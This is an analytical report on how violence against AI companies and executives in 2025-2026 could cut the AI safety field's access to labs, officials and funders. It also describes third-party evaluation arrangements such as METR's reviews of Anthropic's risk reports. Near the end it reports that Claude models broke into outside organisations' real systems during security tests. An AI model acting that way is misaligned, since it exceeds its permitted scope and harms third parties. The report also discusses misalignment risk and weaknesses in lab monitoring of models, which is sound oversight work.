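# How violence would affect AI safety's access to AI labs, governments, funders and recruits

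## What is the inside game, and what violence has there been?

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including human extinction. Some people in the field work at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work in government bodies that test those models, at universities and think tanks, or in activist groups. A handful of funders and training programmes support a large part of the field.

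Much of this work depends on the cooperation of people who could refuse. People in the field often argue that violence in the name of AI risk is wrong and would also destroy the trust behind that cooperation. The argument became much less hypothetical in April 2026, when a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

### What the field fears

The central fear is about AI systems more capable than today's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger, wrote in an April 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, that if AI gets very much smarter, it is liable to become superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training and cannot simply write in its goals. A superintelligent system might therefore end up with goals incompatible with human survival, at a point when people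 could no longer stop it.

Many people who hold this fear build the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's alignment-science lead put the odds of AI killing humanity within ten years at over 10%. These are personal judgements, and many experts think they are far too high.

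Anthropic's lead stayed in his job. The usual argument for staying is that someone will build the technology whether or not any one careful person takes part, so careful people do more good close to where decisions are made.

### Inside game and outside game

That reasoning underlies the inside game, which means seeking change from within institutions or in cooperation with them, as an employee, tester or adviser. A clear example is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that recruited technical staff from leading labs to evaluate AI models. Other countries then set up similar institutes.

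The field had practical reasons to start this way. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most politicians and voters regarded AI extinction as science fiction, if they had heard of it at all. A mass campaign would have had little public support to draw on, but a small number of technically trained people could get jobs in labs or get an official to listen. Temperament probably played a part too. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

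Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (November 2025) credits insiders with helping to bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act, and the labs' decisions to give computing power to safety research. President Trump has since rescinded the order, and the EU has moved to soften and delay its law. Critics suspect that labs use their safety staff for safetywashing, which means improving a company's image without making its conduct safer.

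The outside game means seeking change through public pressure, such as protest, campaigning and litigation. In 2025 Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He told Transformer that a one-day protest does not pressure a company, but coming back every day and "actually being annoying" does.

Many people do some of both. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, used an outsider's tactic when they made a joint public appeal about the pace of AI development. The worry about being discredited by other people's tactics did not begin with violence. In September 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht, who had lawful protest in mind, argued against building a popular movement at all, partly because it would expose "reasonable AI safety organisations" to association with protesters whom the public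 sees as cranks.

### What counts as violence

Violence here means attacks on people, arson and similar attacks on property, and credible threats of either. It doesn't include lawful protest, nor does it include hunger strikes or peaceful civil disobedience, even if they are illegal. For example, in February 2025 police arrested protesters who had locked the front doors of an OpenAI office. This report doesn't count that protest as violence, although it was illegal.

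State enforcement is also a separate matter. Yudkowsky wants law to prevent superintelligence and accepts that law ultimately rests on force. He says lawful force differs from private violence because it comes from a few known sources, whose rules people can learn and avoid breaking.

Counting attacks on property as violence needs some defence, because the lawyers in the Altman case disagree about it. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that Diamond Ward, the suspect's public defender, called the case "a property crime at best" and pointed out that no one was injured. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, told the court it was "frankly luck" that nobody was hurt. Ward's argument may be a good answer to a charge of attempted murder, but it is a weaker reason not to count arson as violence, since a fire at an occupied house or office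 endangers the people inside.

Threats belong in the definition for a similar reason, since a credible threat can shut an office and frighten its staff even if nobody is touched. A definition this broad covers both a scorched gate and a killing, so the details of each incident matter.

### The incidents, November 2025 to July 2026

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023 to campaign for a halt to the most dangerous AI development. Elmore's PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI but wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told the reporter Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. In 2024 the two men started Stop AI, which had a policy of nonviolence and favoured blockades.

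**November 2025.** In a statement reposted with WIRED's report of the episode, Stop AI's leaders alleged that Kirchner had assaulted another member who refused him access to the group's money, and had spoken of renouncing nonviolence. They said they had expelled him, told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers, and alerted security staff at the major AI companies. On Friday 21 November, callers told San Francisco police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". OpenAI told its staff in the city to stay indoors. Those who left later were told to take off their badges and avoid clothes with the company logo.

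It is unclear how serious the danger was. A police dispatcher's recording included a claim that Kirchner might have bought weapons. Stop AI's leaders said they did not believe he had any and knew of no specific threat. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff that day that there was no sign of "active threat activity". Kirchner had disappeared by then, and Goldman reported that he was still missing in mid-April 2026.

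The fullest account of the attack on Altman's home is an affidavit by an FBI special agent, Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*. Villalobos alleged that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw an incendiary device at the property and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. No one was injured in either incident. The affidavit is one-sided because it only had to show probable cause, and Villalobos noted leaving out facts not needed for that.

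Two days later, on **12 April 2026**, a 25-year-old and a 23-year-old allegedly fired at Altman's house from a car. Police caught the pair, but Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they had meant to target Altman.

On **15 April 2026**, a man got into Anthropic's lobby carrying an envelope with a senior executive's name on it and told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn someone, so it is unclear whether he was making a threat or reporting one. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. The *Wall Street Journal* found the episode in security records, and a forum post, *Public AI Blow Back*, quotes the newspaper's account.

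The lobby incident became public in July 2026, when the *Journal* reported that violent threats against AI companies were rising and leading to security incidents. The report, which Hindustan Times also ran as *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026), described fear among executives at Anthropic and across the industry.

### The criminal case

Moreno-Gama faces two prosecutions. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced these charges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), which notes that defendants are presumed innocent until proven guilty.

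California has brought a heavier case, with eight counts that include attempted arson and two of attempted murder. The district attorney alleges that Moreno-Gama tried to kill Altman and a security guard at the house, and said he could face 19 years to life in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. Judge Kenneth Wine refused to release him before trial, citing weeks of alleged planning, though he acknowledged that Moreno-Gama might be "seriously mentally ill". *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, Courthouse News' report on the bail hearing, adds that Moreno-Gama had started seeing a psychiatrist in February.

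In June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf two days before the attack. Maxwell (2026) wrote in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were considering whether he had help.

On 8 July the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. His lawyer said that Moreno-Gama was in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack, and that the defence was not pursuing diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial, as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

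### Which incidents concern extinction

Some of this violence has little to do with AI safety. The clearest example is a shooting in Indianapolis in April 2026. A city councilman who had supported rezoning land for a data centre said someone fired 13 rounds at his home and left a note reading "no data centers". Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* grouped this shooting with the attacks in San Francisco, and reported no clear trend of AI-related violence so far. Objections to data centres usually concern water use and electricity bills, and people can hold them without believing that AI could kill anyone.

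The firebombing has the best-documented link to fear of extinction. Villalobos described a three-part document that police found on Moreno-Gama. One part was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", and another named executives and investors at several AI companies. A Substack newsletter that investigators attribute to him also predicted that AI would wipe out humanity.

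Even here, the motive may be mixed. The Week's *AI* reports that Moreno-Gama had posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering a health-insurance executive. Hostility to chief executives as a class is a different motive from fear of superintelligence, though one person can have both. The claim of psychosis complicates the question of motive but doesn't settle it, since an ill person can still take his reasons from ideas in circulation.

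Kirchner's case is harder to classify than his old job suggests. Stop AI campaigns for a permanent ban on superintelligence, and its leaders feared he would go after the people building it. But in an earlier press release he had said he would find "life not worth living" if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs, which expresses a fear of human uselessness at least as much as of human extinction.

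The shots on 12 April and the visit to Anthropic's lobby have no known motive. The rise in threats that the *Journal* reported was part of a broad backlash, and nobody has published a breakdown by grievance. On the evidence so far, one physical attack and one alleged threat are connected to the AI safety movement. The attack is connected more firmly by the attacker's stated ideas than by ties to any organisation.

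### What PauseAI and Stop AI said about the suspect

After the attack, some commentators described Moreno-Gama as a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. He had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator started deleting his messages, as was routine with a ban, but stopped once the group realised that investigators might want them.

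One message from December 2025 has drawn particular attention: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." It could come from someone planning a crime or someone planning to write to a senator.

His contact with Stop AI was briefer but, in hindsight, more alarming. The group says he joined its public forum some months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

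Both groups have an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him, but their accounts are specific enough to check and include admissions that a purely defensive statement would have left out. PauseAI's description of him as a "lone individual" is less reliable because it predates the police search for a possible accomplice. No public evidence suggests that any accomplice had ties to either group.

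The dispute is also about rhetoric. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it was a mistake to conflate people who want to destroy technology by force with people who want to regulate or pause it. Weiss-Blatt's criticism is more awkward for the field as a whole than questions about membership. A group can show that a suspect never attended its meetings, but senior staff at Anthropic share PauseAI's warning about extinction.

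## How would violence cut off access?

The case that violence would damage AI safety is largely a prediction about how gatekeepers would react to it. A gatekeeper is anyone who decides whether an outsider gets access, a meeting, money or a job. A senior researcher at Anthropic can warn that AI may kill everyone and keep their access to the company because colleagues know and trust them, but an outsider who gives the same warning gets in only if someone at the company allows it.

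The fullest statement of the case is *Rejecting violence as an AI safety strategy*, a post on LessWrong, a forum used by many people in the field. It lists eighteen reasons to think attacks on AI developers would raise the risk of extinction. About half describe how the field would lose access. Some of the others have little to do with access, such as the point that states have far more force than any activist.

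According to the post, lab leaders would keep their distance from anyone sympathetic to safety concerns, and tighter security would end the "chance encounters where minds might change". Companies would cite the danger as a reason to classify research and cancel external audits. Staff would unite around a colleague who had been hurt, and might come to see a worried co-worker as a security threat. Politicians would cancel meetings and turn down briefings. Payment processors, web hosts and venues would blacklist safety organisations, which would block their funding. Careful researchers would avoid a stigmatised field and leave AI development to people more willing to take risks. The Chinese government would probably stop dealing with any movement that had links to violence, which would remove much of the hope for an international agreement.

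The post qualifies nearly all of these claims with "likely" or "could", and gives no historical case in which any of this happened. The argument has also had little scrutiny from opponents. One commenter pointed out that people who favour terrorism will not publicly correct an argument against it. The author replied that two AI systems had checked for mistakes, and that one had suggested including the best case for violence. The author left that out for fear that readers would quote it out of context. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that most people who have checked the argument already agreed with its conclusion.

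### Five premises

The post's predictions are easier to test as one argument with five premises:

1. The field has influence mainly because its members have access to labs, officials and funders.
2. Most of that access is discretionary, which means that a lab or official grants it by choice and can withdraw it at will. The choice rests on trust.
3. An attack lowers gatekeepers' trust in everyone who shares the attacker's stated belief.
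4. Gatekeepers cannot cheaply tell harmless believers from dangerous ones.
5. The field loses more in this way than it could gain from the attack.

Yudkowsky gives a small example of influence through access in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Some politicians asked for his opinion of a proposed national ban on new data centres. He replied that a superintelligence in another country's data centre could kill them just as easily. They later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules, and he thinks it plausible that his reply contributed. This is one anecdote from an interested party, and accounts from the politicians would be better evidence. Losing access would matter much less to the field if people without it had won similar changes through elections, lawsuits or street campaigns.

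The claim that access is discretionary is the easiest to check, because much of the answer is in contracts and statutes. Access is mandated, not discretionary, if a law or binding contract requires it. A frightened executive can cancel a dinner or end a research collaboration, but cannot lawfully refuse an inspection that a statute requires. It is harder to establish whether discretionary access depends on trust. A lab might let testers in because it wants their findings, or because their presence makes it look responsible. Such access should last as long as it is useful to the lab, whatever its managers feel about the testers.

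There was a lot of guilt by association after the attack on Altman's home. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026) that a White House official had treated it as incitement merely to claim that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a dispute over White House adviser Sriram Krishnan's reaction, in which some X users pointed out that AI executives have often warned of disaster too.

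Those users had found a weakness in the premise. A lab cannot distrust everyone who thinks AI might cause extinction, because that group includes its own leadership. It would need a narrower category, perhaps strangers who hold the belief, or believers who campaign against the company. A politician, however, could avoid the whole field, so the premise seems more plausible for governments than for labs.

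A fair test would compare outsiders who worry about extinction with outsiders who don't, when a lab knows equally little about both groups. The premise would hold if only the worried ones lost access after an attack. If everyone faced the same new locks and badge checks, the lab would simply have tightened its security. Surveys of public opinion are weaker evidence because the public doesn't decide whom labs admit, but a comment under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cites a 2021 meta-analysis that found no significant effect of violent protest on support for the protesters' cause.

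A gatekeeper might cut off access even without fearing for their safety. *Terrorism is bad actually*, a Substack essay, argues that society depends on people settling disputes with words, so even sympathisers turn against those who break that rule. This explains anger at an attacker well, but it explains distrust of people who condemned him less well, unless gatekeepers think the movement could have restrained him.

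Publicly condemning violence does little to help a gatekeeper tell dangerous people from harmless ones, because both can do it equally easily. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, the policy writer Dean Ball said that condemnations from leading figures in the pause movement felt like the line "this is not financial advice". Mowshowitz describes some critics who dismiss every condemnation as public relations and others who take it as proof that the speaker never believed AI was dangerous, so no statement would satisfy both groups.

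Conduct is a better guide, though the known cases are mixed. A stranger could have learned little from Moreno-Gama's messages on PauseAI's server. Elmore told Goldman that her organisation vets its volunteers but that Moreno-Gama "didn't get any further in onboarding", so it is impossible to know whether the vetting would have caught him. Stop AI's own warning about Kirchner required almost no effort from the labs, which counts against the premise.

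A more general problem for any check is that attackers are rare. Suppose that one applicant in 100,000 is dangerous and that a background check wrongly flags 1% of harmless people. It would flag about 1,000 harmless applicants for every dangerous one. A lab might lose little by turning them all away, but they would include many of the researchers it had wanted to meet. This argument would fail if ordinary checks, such as references and a work history, wrongly flagged far fewer than 1% of harmless people.

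Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that violence would gain almost nothing to offset the loss of access, because stopping one executive, researcher or company does not change where AI is heading. If Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, he would be fired and replaced. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed. A commenter on *Terrorism is bad actually* replied that someone who thinks disaster is close and international cooperation hopeless might value even a month or two of delay. The commenter rejected violence, but thought that worries about AI did not by themselves rule out this reasoning. It depends on violence actually causing a delay, though, and *Rejecting violence as an AI safety strategy* predicts that frightened leaders would speed up. Neither side has evidence about how fast a lab works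 after an attack. A lasting slowdown across the whole industry would refute the claim that violence loses more than it gains, and so would a movement that used violence and kept its access.

Yudkowsky's reasoning also poses a problem for the argument it is meant to support. If executives are so easy to replace, persuading one of them over dinner changes little, so losing the chance to do so matters little. The argument holds only if access produces something that outlasts the person who granted it, such as test results, technical knowledge that lawmakers can use, or rules that bind every company at once. Yudkowsky wants an international ban, so on his view losing access to governments would matter most.

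### An invented example

This example, with invented figures, shows how an attack could lead a lab to turn away someone who had nothing to do with it. A lab is deciding whether to let an outside researcher visit. The visit is worth $200,000 to the lab, and a dangerous visitor could do $1 billion of harm. The lab admits the researcher if the benefit is greater than the expected harm, which is the chance of harm multiplied by its size.

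Before any attack, the lab puts the chance that the researcher will do harm at 1 in 100,000. The expected cost is $10,000, so the lab grants access. After an attack by someone with similar beliefs, the lab raises its estimate to 1 in 2,000. The researcher hasn't changed, but the expected cost is now $500,000, so the lab refuses access.

Suppose the lab can vet the researcher for $20,000, and vetting cuts the higher risk a hundredfold, to 1 in 200,000. The remaining expected harm is $5,000. The total cost is then $25,000, so the lab admits the researcher again.

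Vetting would have wasted money before the attack, because the lab would have paid $20,000 to remove at most $10,000 of expected harm. This may be partly why so much contact is informal in quiet times. A second outsider might carry the same risk but only want a chat, which is worth $15,000 to the lab.

| Situation | Believed risk | Expected harm | Cost of vetting | Total cost | Visit worth $200,000 | Chat worth $15,000 |
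|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack, no vetting | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | Admit | Admit |
| After the attack, no vetting | 1 in 2,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| After the attack, with vetting | 1 in 200,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | Admit | Refuse |

The chat does not resume, because it is worth less than the cost of checking the person. Vetted, formal access should therefore survive an attack better than informal contact. Testers with a contract should keep their access, while open events, corridor conversations and visits from unknown students become rarer. Vetting also costs less per visit for people who come often, since an organisation that sends the same evaluator every month can spread the $20,000 over many visits, but a newcomer who wants one meeting cannot. The example therefore favours partial insiders, people whom a lab does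 not employ but who have some of an employee's access to its models, data or staff, and is worst for people trying to enter the field.

The lab would cut off the researcher's access only if it believed the risk was above 1 in 5,000, which is twenty times its starting estimate. A tenfold rise would bring the expected cost to $100,000, and the researcher would keep access. One attack may not justify a larger rise than that. If 50,000 people held the attacker's belief and one of them attacked, a lab that divided the number of attackers by the number of believers would estimate the risk at 1 in 50,000 and maintain access. To reach 1 in 2,000, it would have to count only a small group, such as active campaigners, or base its estimate on fear.

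Fear may well make real gatekeepers stricter than the example suggests. A security manager who lets in an attacker will probably lose their job, while one who turns away a useful researcher may never hear about it.

The prediction about formal access conflicts with one claim in *Rejecting violence as an AI safety strategy*, that labs would cancel external audits. Labs could keep audits by known organisations, because they can vet the auditors. If a lab dropped its auditors after an attack but kept its other contractors, fear would be a poor explanation. It would be more natural to suspect that someone at the lab had already wanted the auditors gone and used the attack as an excuse.

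The same reasoning makes the post's prediction about internal critics doubtful. Employees have already been through the lab's checks, and their managers see them every day. But an employee can do far more damage than a visitor. If the possible harm were $100 billion, even a 1 in 200,000 risk would have an expected cost of $500,000, and a manager might treat strong views about extinction as a warning sign. The lab employees' public appeal in July 2026 suggests that this had not yet happened on a large scale.

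The example fits politicians and funders less well, because they often fear bad publicity. Suppose that being seen with anyone from the field would do $300,000 of damage to their reputation, however harmless the visitor. Vetting would not reduce that damage, so the total cost would be $325,000 and they would refuse to meet. The prediction could even reverse, because formal meetings leave public records, unlike most private conversations. A senator might cancel a hearing but keep taking the witness's calls. Anyone gathering evidence about lost access therefore has to distinguish fear of attack from fear of embarrassment, since they threaten different kinds of contact.

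### Would a violent faction seem separate?

The most direct objection to the whole argument comes from a commenter on *Rejecting violence as an AI safety strategy*, who also condemned violence. The commenter thought that any attacks would probably come from a separate faction that wanted to distinguish itself from mainstream AI safety. Environmentalism has had a few "ecoterrorist" and "deep green" groups, the commenter wrote, but they are clearly distinct from mainstream climate activism and do not seem to have affected it much. If gatekeepers can tell a violent faction from mainstream AI safety, they have no reason to punish the mainstream.

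One answer to this is that the word "ecoterrorist" tarnished peaceful environmentalists too. A few activists committed arson or drove spikes into trees, and their acts popularised a word that made the whole movement sound more dangerous than it was. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it from the word alone. The commenter used the same word to distinguish the violent few from everyone else, so it can also help the moderates.

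Official records are more informative. In September 2010 the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, published a review of how the FBI had investigated several American advocacy groups between 2001 and 2006. One was the animal rights organisation PETA. The FBI had opened cases on PETA and several individuals to find out whether the group or its leaders were funding or directing crimes by the Animal Liberation Front, a separate and more extreme group. Most of these investigations were within the rules. But the inspector general found that the stated facts in one person's case did not justify any investigation, and that agents had unreasonably kept another case open for six years.

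The review also covered Greenpeace. The FBI had classified some investigations of nonviolent civil disobedience as "Acts of Terrorism", which put the people investigated on watch lists while the cases were open. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI improperly investigated activists, Justice Department review finds* (2010) reported that the inspector general, Glenn Fine, called some of the FBI's tactics "troubling".

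PETA's case answers the objection better than Greenpeace's, because PETA's separate name and leadership did not keep investigators away, whereas the FBI suspected Greenpeace members of offences such as trespass and vandalism during their own protests. The review also gives the objection some support. In PETA's case the FBI was looking for money and instructions passing between two groups, which is a much narrower test than shared belief, and the inspector general did not find that the FBI had targeted any of the groups for their speech. These investigations took place in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when an American agency might have been unusually quick to see terrorism. The review does not cover whether officials stopped talking to either organisation, and an investigation alone does not show that they did.

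Another problem with the objection is that it assumes the attackers would be an organised faction. Such a group has a name and usually someone who explains how it differs from the moderates, but a lone attacker may have only a belief, so people describe him by that. After the firebombing of Altman's home, for example, Goldman reported that PauseAI and Stop AI were both facing questions within days about a man who belonged to neither. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and had to answer for him even though she had no reason to think he had much to do with her group. Some members of Stop AI were anxious about being linked to the attack. Elmore expects the confusion to fade as the public learns more about AI and finds that it is "not so easy to paint [all of us] with one brush".

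People inside the field have not clearly separated it from the violence either. Agustín Covarrubias is co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attacks, but that it was time to think about how to stop its debates from inspiring extremist ideas. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, went further. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, he thinks activism by non-experts now adds little, because experts are already speaking about the risks, and does great harm through violent outbreaks. A gatekeeper who agreed with Critch would shut out activists but not experts, so peaceful protesters would lose access along with violent ones.

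## How much safety research depends on the labs' cooperation?

Researchers can do some safety work without a frontier lab's cooperation. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or pay to send prompts to a commercial model. But labs often have models that the public cannot use yet, and they keep most of the evidence about how they train and monitor their models inside the company. Researchers need a lab's permission to study its unreleased models or its internal practices.

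Nearly all of this permission is discretionary. It comes in several forms, and a lab could withdraw some of them without anyone outside noticing.

### What labs grant, and how they can take it back

A job on a lab's safety team gives the deepest access. An employee can run experiments on a model that is still in training, and can sometimes change how the lab trains or monitors it. But the lab chooses whom to hire, and it can later dismiss them or, less visibly, move them to other work or cut their computing power. Employment contracts make dismissal slower than cancelling a visitor's pass, but they don't usually give anyone a right to work on a particular model, so a researcher who had lost managers' trust might stay employed without that access.

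Pre-release testing lets outsiders look for dangerous abilities while the lab can still delay a launch. On 26 June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published the results of one such test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The public can run many of the same tests after a launch, but by then any dangerous ability is already available to users. A lab can end this kind of access by not sending testers its next model.

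Labs use some models only for their own work and never release them. In February and March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the results. METR told its supporters in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that the depth of access had let it put a limit on how large the risk could be, without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR had a reason to stress the value of its work to supporters, but it is hard to see how anyone could have assessed agents inside four companies from outside.

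Access to a model's internals matters most for interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is doing by examining its computations. A person using a public interface sees mainly the model's text output. A researcher with the weights can also record activity inside the model and look for signs that it is concealing something, and one with the training data can try to trace where a behaviour came from. Labs have a commercial reason to guard both, since a rival with the weights could run the model itself. They can let an outsider work with the internals on company computers and close the account afterwards.

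Labs can also show outsiders unpublished documents about risk, as Anthropic has done with METR since 2025. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's evidence included internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised its report during the review, so METR reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public text to change to resemble the later one (METR 2026). A private reader may therefore be able to influence what a lab publishes as well as criticise it.

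A lab can also discover problems while preparing evidence for outsiders. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it might well have missed it, or found it much later, if it hadn't been preparing files for an outside group.

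Joint papers combine an outsider's idea or method with what only the lab has, such as an unreleased model and staff who know how it works. The lab can decline the next project or be slow to approve a draft. It cannot withdraw findings that other people have already read, so a loss of trust would affect only future papers.

Lab-run fellowships, such as Anthropic's fellows programme, give non-employees a few months of funding and supervision. The research may need little secret material, and a fellow could often do a similar project with an open-weight model and a university supervisor. The lab also offers advice from people who build frontier models and a chance to impress them. A lab can withdraw these opportunities by cancelling the next round or choosing different people, and rejected applicants would find it hard to tell whether their views had counted against them.

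### Partial insiders

Employees and outsiders are the two ends of a range. Many useful people sit somewhere between them, as partial insiders. An employee's position has several parts, which a lab can grant separately:

- the lab's materials, such as model weights, training data, code, internal test results, incident reports and records of user conversations
- resources, such as computing power, high usage limits, internal tools and versions of models without the usual safeguards
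- information about how the lab trains its models, what it plans to train next and whether anyone there is breaking the law
- influence, from being able to contact the chief executive to having a say in a release or permission to change the code
- constraints, such as confidentiality agreements, shares in the company, friendships with its staff and a sense of belonging, all of which can make criticism harder.

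Labs can grant these kinds of access separately. Even employees don't have all of them, because labs restrict sensitive projects to the people who work on them. An outsider who needs only training data can ask for just that, which gives the lab less to worry about.

The clearest example began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave METR staff what it called "employee-like access". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed in September that every frontier lab do the same. Six METR employees received company equipment, a place to work and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see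 the evidence in private and publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto those conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require the evaluators to remove some sensitive details.

The critic SE Gyges thinks this arrangement is close to worthless as a check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

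These ties are a weakness in an auditor, but they probably make METR less likely to lose its access after violence. People usually become partial insiders by doing small projects first, getting friends at the lab to vouch for them and showing that they can keep a secret. Someone with no friends there has nobody to vouch for them, and staff might become slower to recommend acquaintances after an attack.

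Few people have very deep access. Besides METR's six at Anthropic, three outsiders worked at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 on the investigation described below. Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The list of evaluators covers only Anthropic's partners, so it is a minimum for the industry.

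Counting the safety researchers inside and outside the labs would be a poor way to measure dependence on the labs. It would group a doctoral student who works only on downloaded models with a METR employee who has a desk at Anthropic, since both are outside the labs. Some people also fit several descriptions. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, but took part in the OpenAI investigation as a METR contractor, working on OpenAI's premises.

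So much of the deepest access runs through METR that, if the labs stopped trusting it, the field would lose far more than METR's headcount suggests. Accenture's presence on Anthropic's list suggests that a lab that wanted outside scrutiny but had become wary of people who fear extinction could hire a conventional consulting firm instead. The lab would still have external audits, but the AI safety field would no longer be doing them.

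### What METR learned from Anthropic's private risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, argued that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about the report, the 186-page public version covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

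Anthropic's argument about misalignment rests on three claims: its models are unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and the company's monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the damage if something did go wrong. If one claim were wrong, it would not matter very much as long as the other two held.

METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They did not have employee-like access because they had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced it. Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or stopped its publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers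 said that they made small changes after its comments but kept all their conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

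After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who read only the published report would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, and no way to know it.

A judgement that the risk is low because models are limited may also go out of date when the models improve. Someone then has to review the risk again, so METR needs Anthropic to keep agreeing to reviews.

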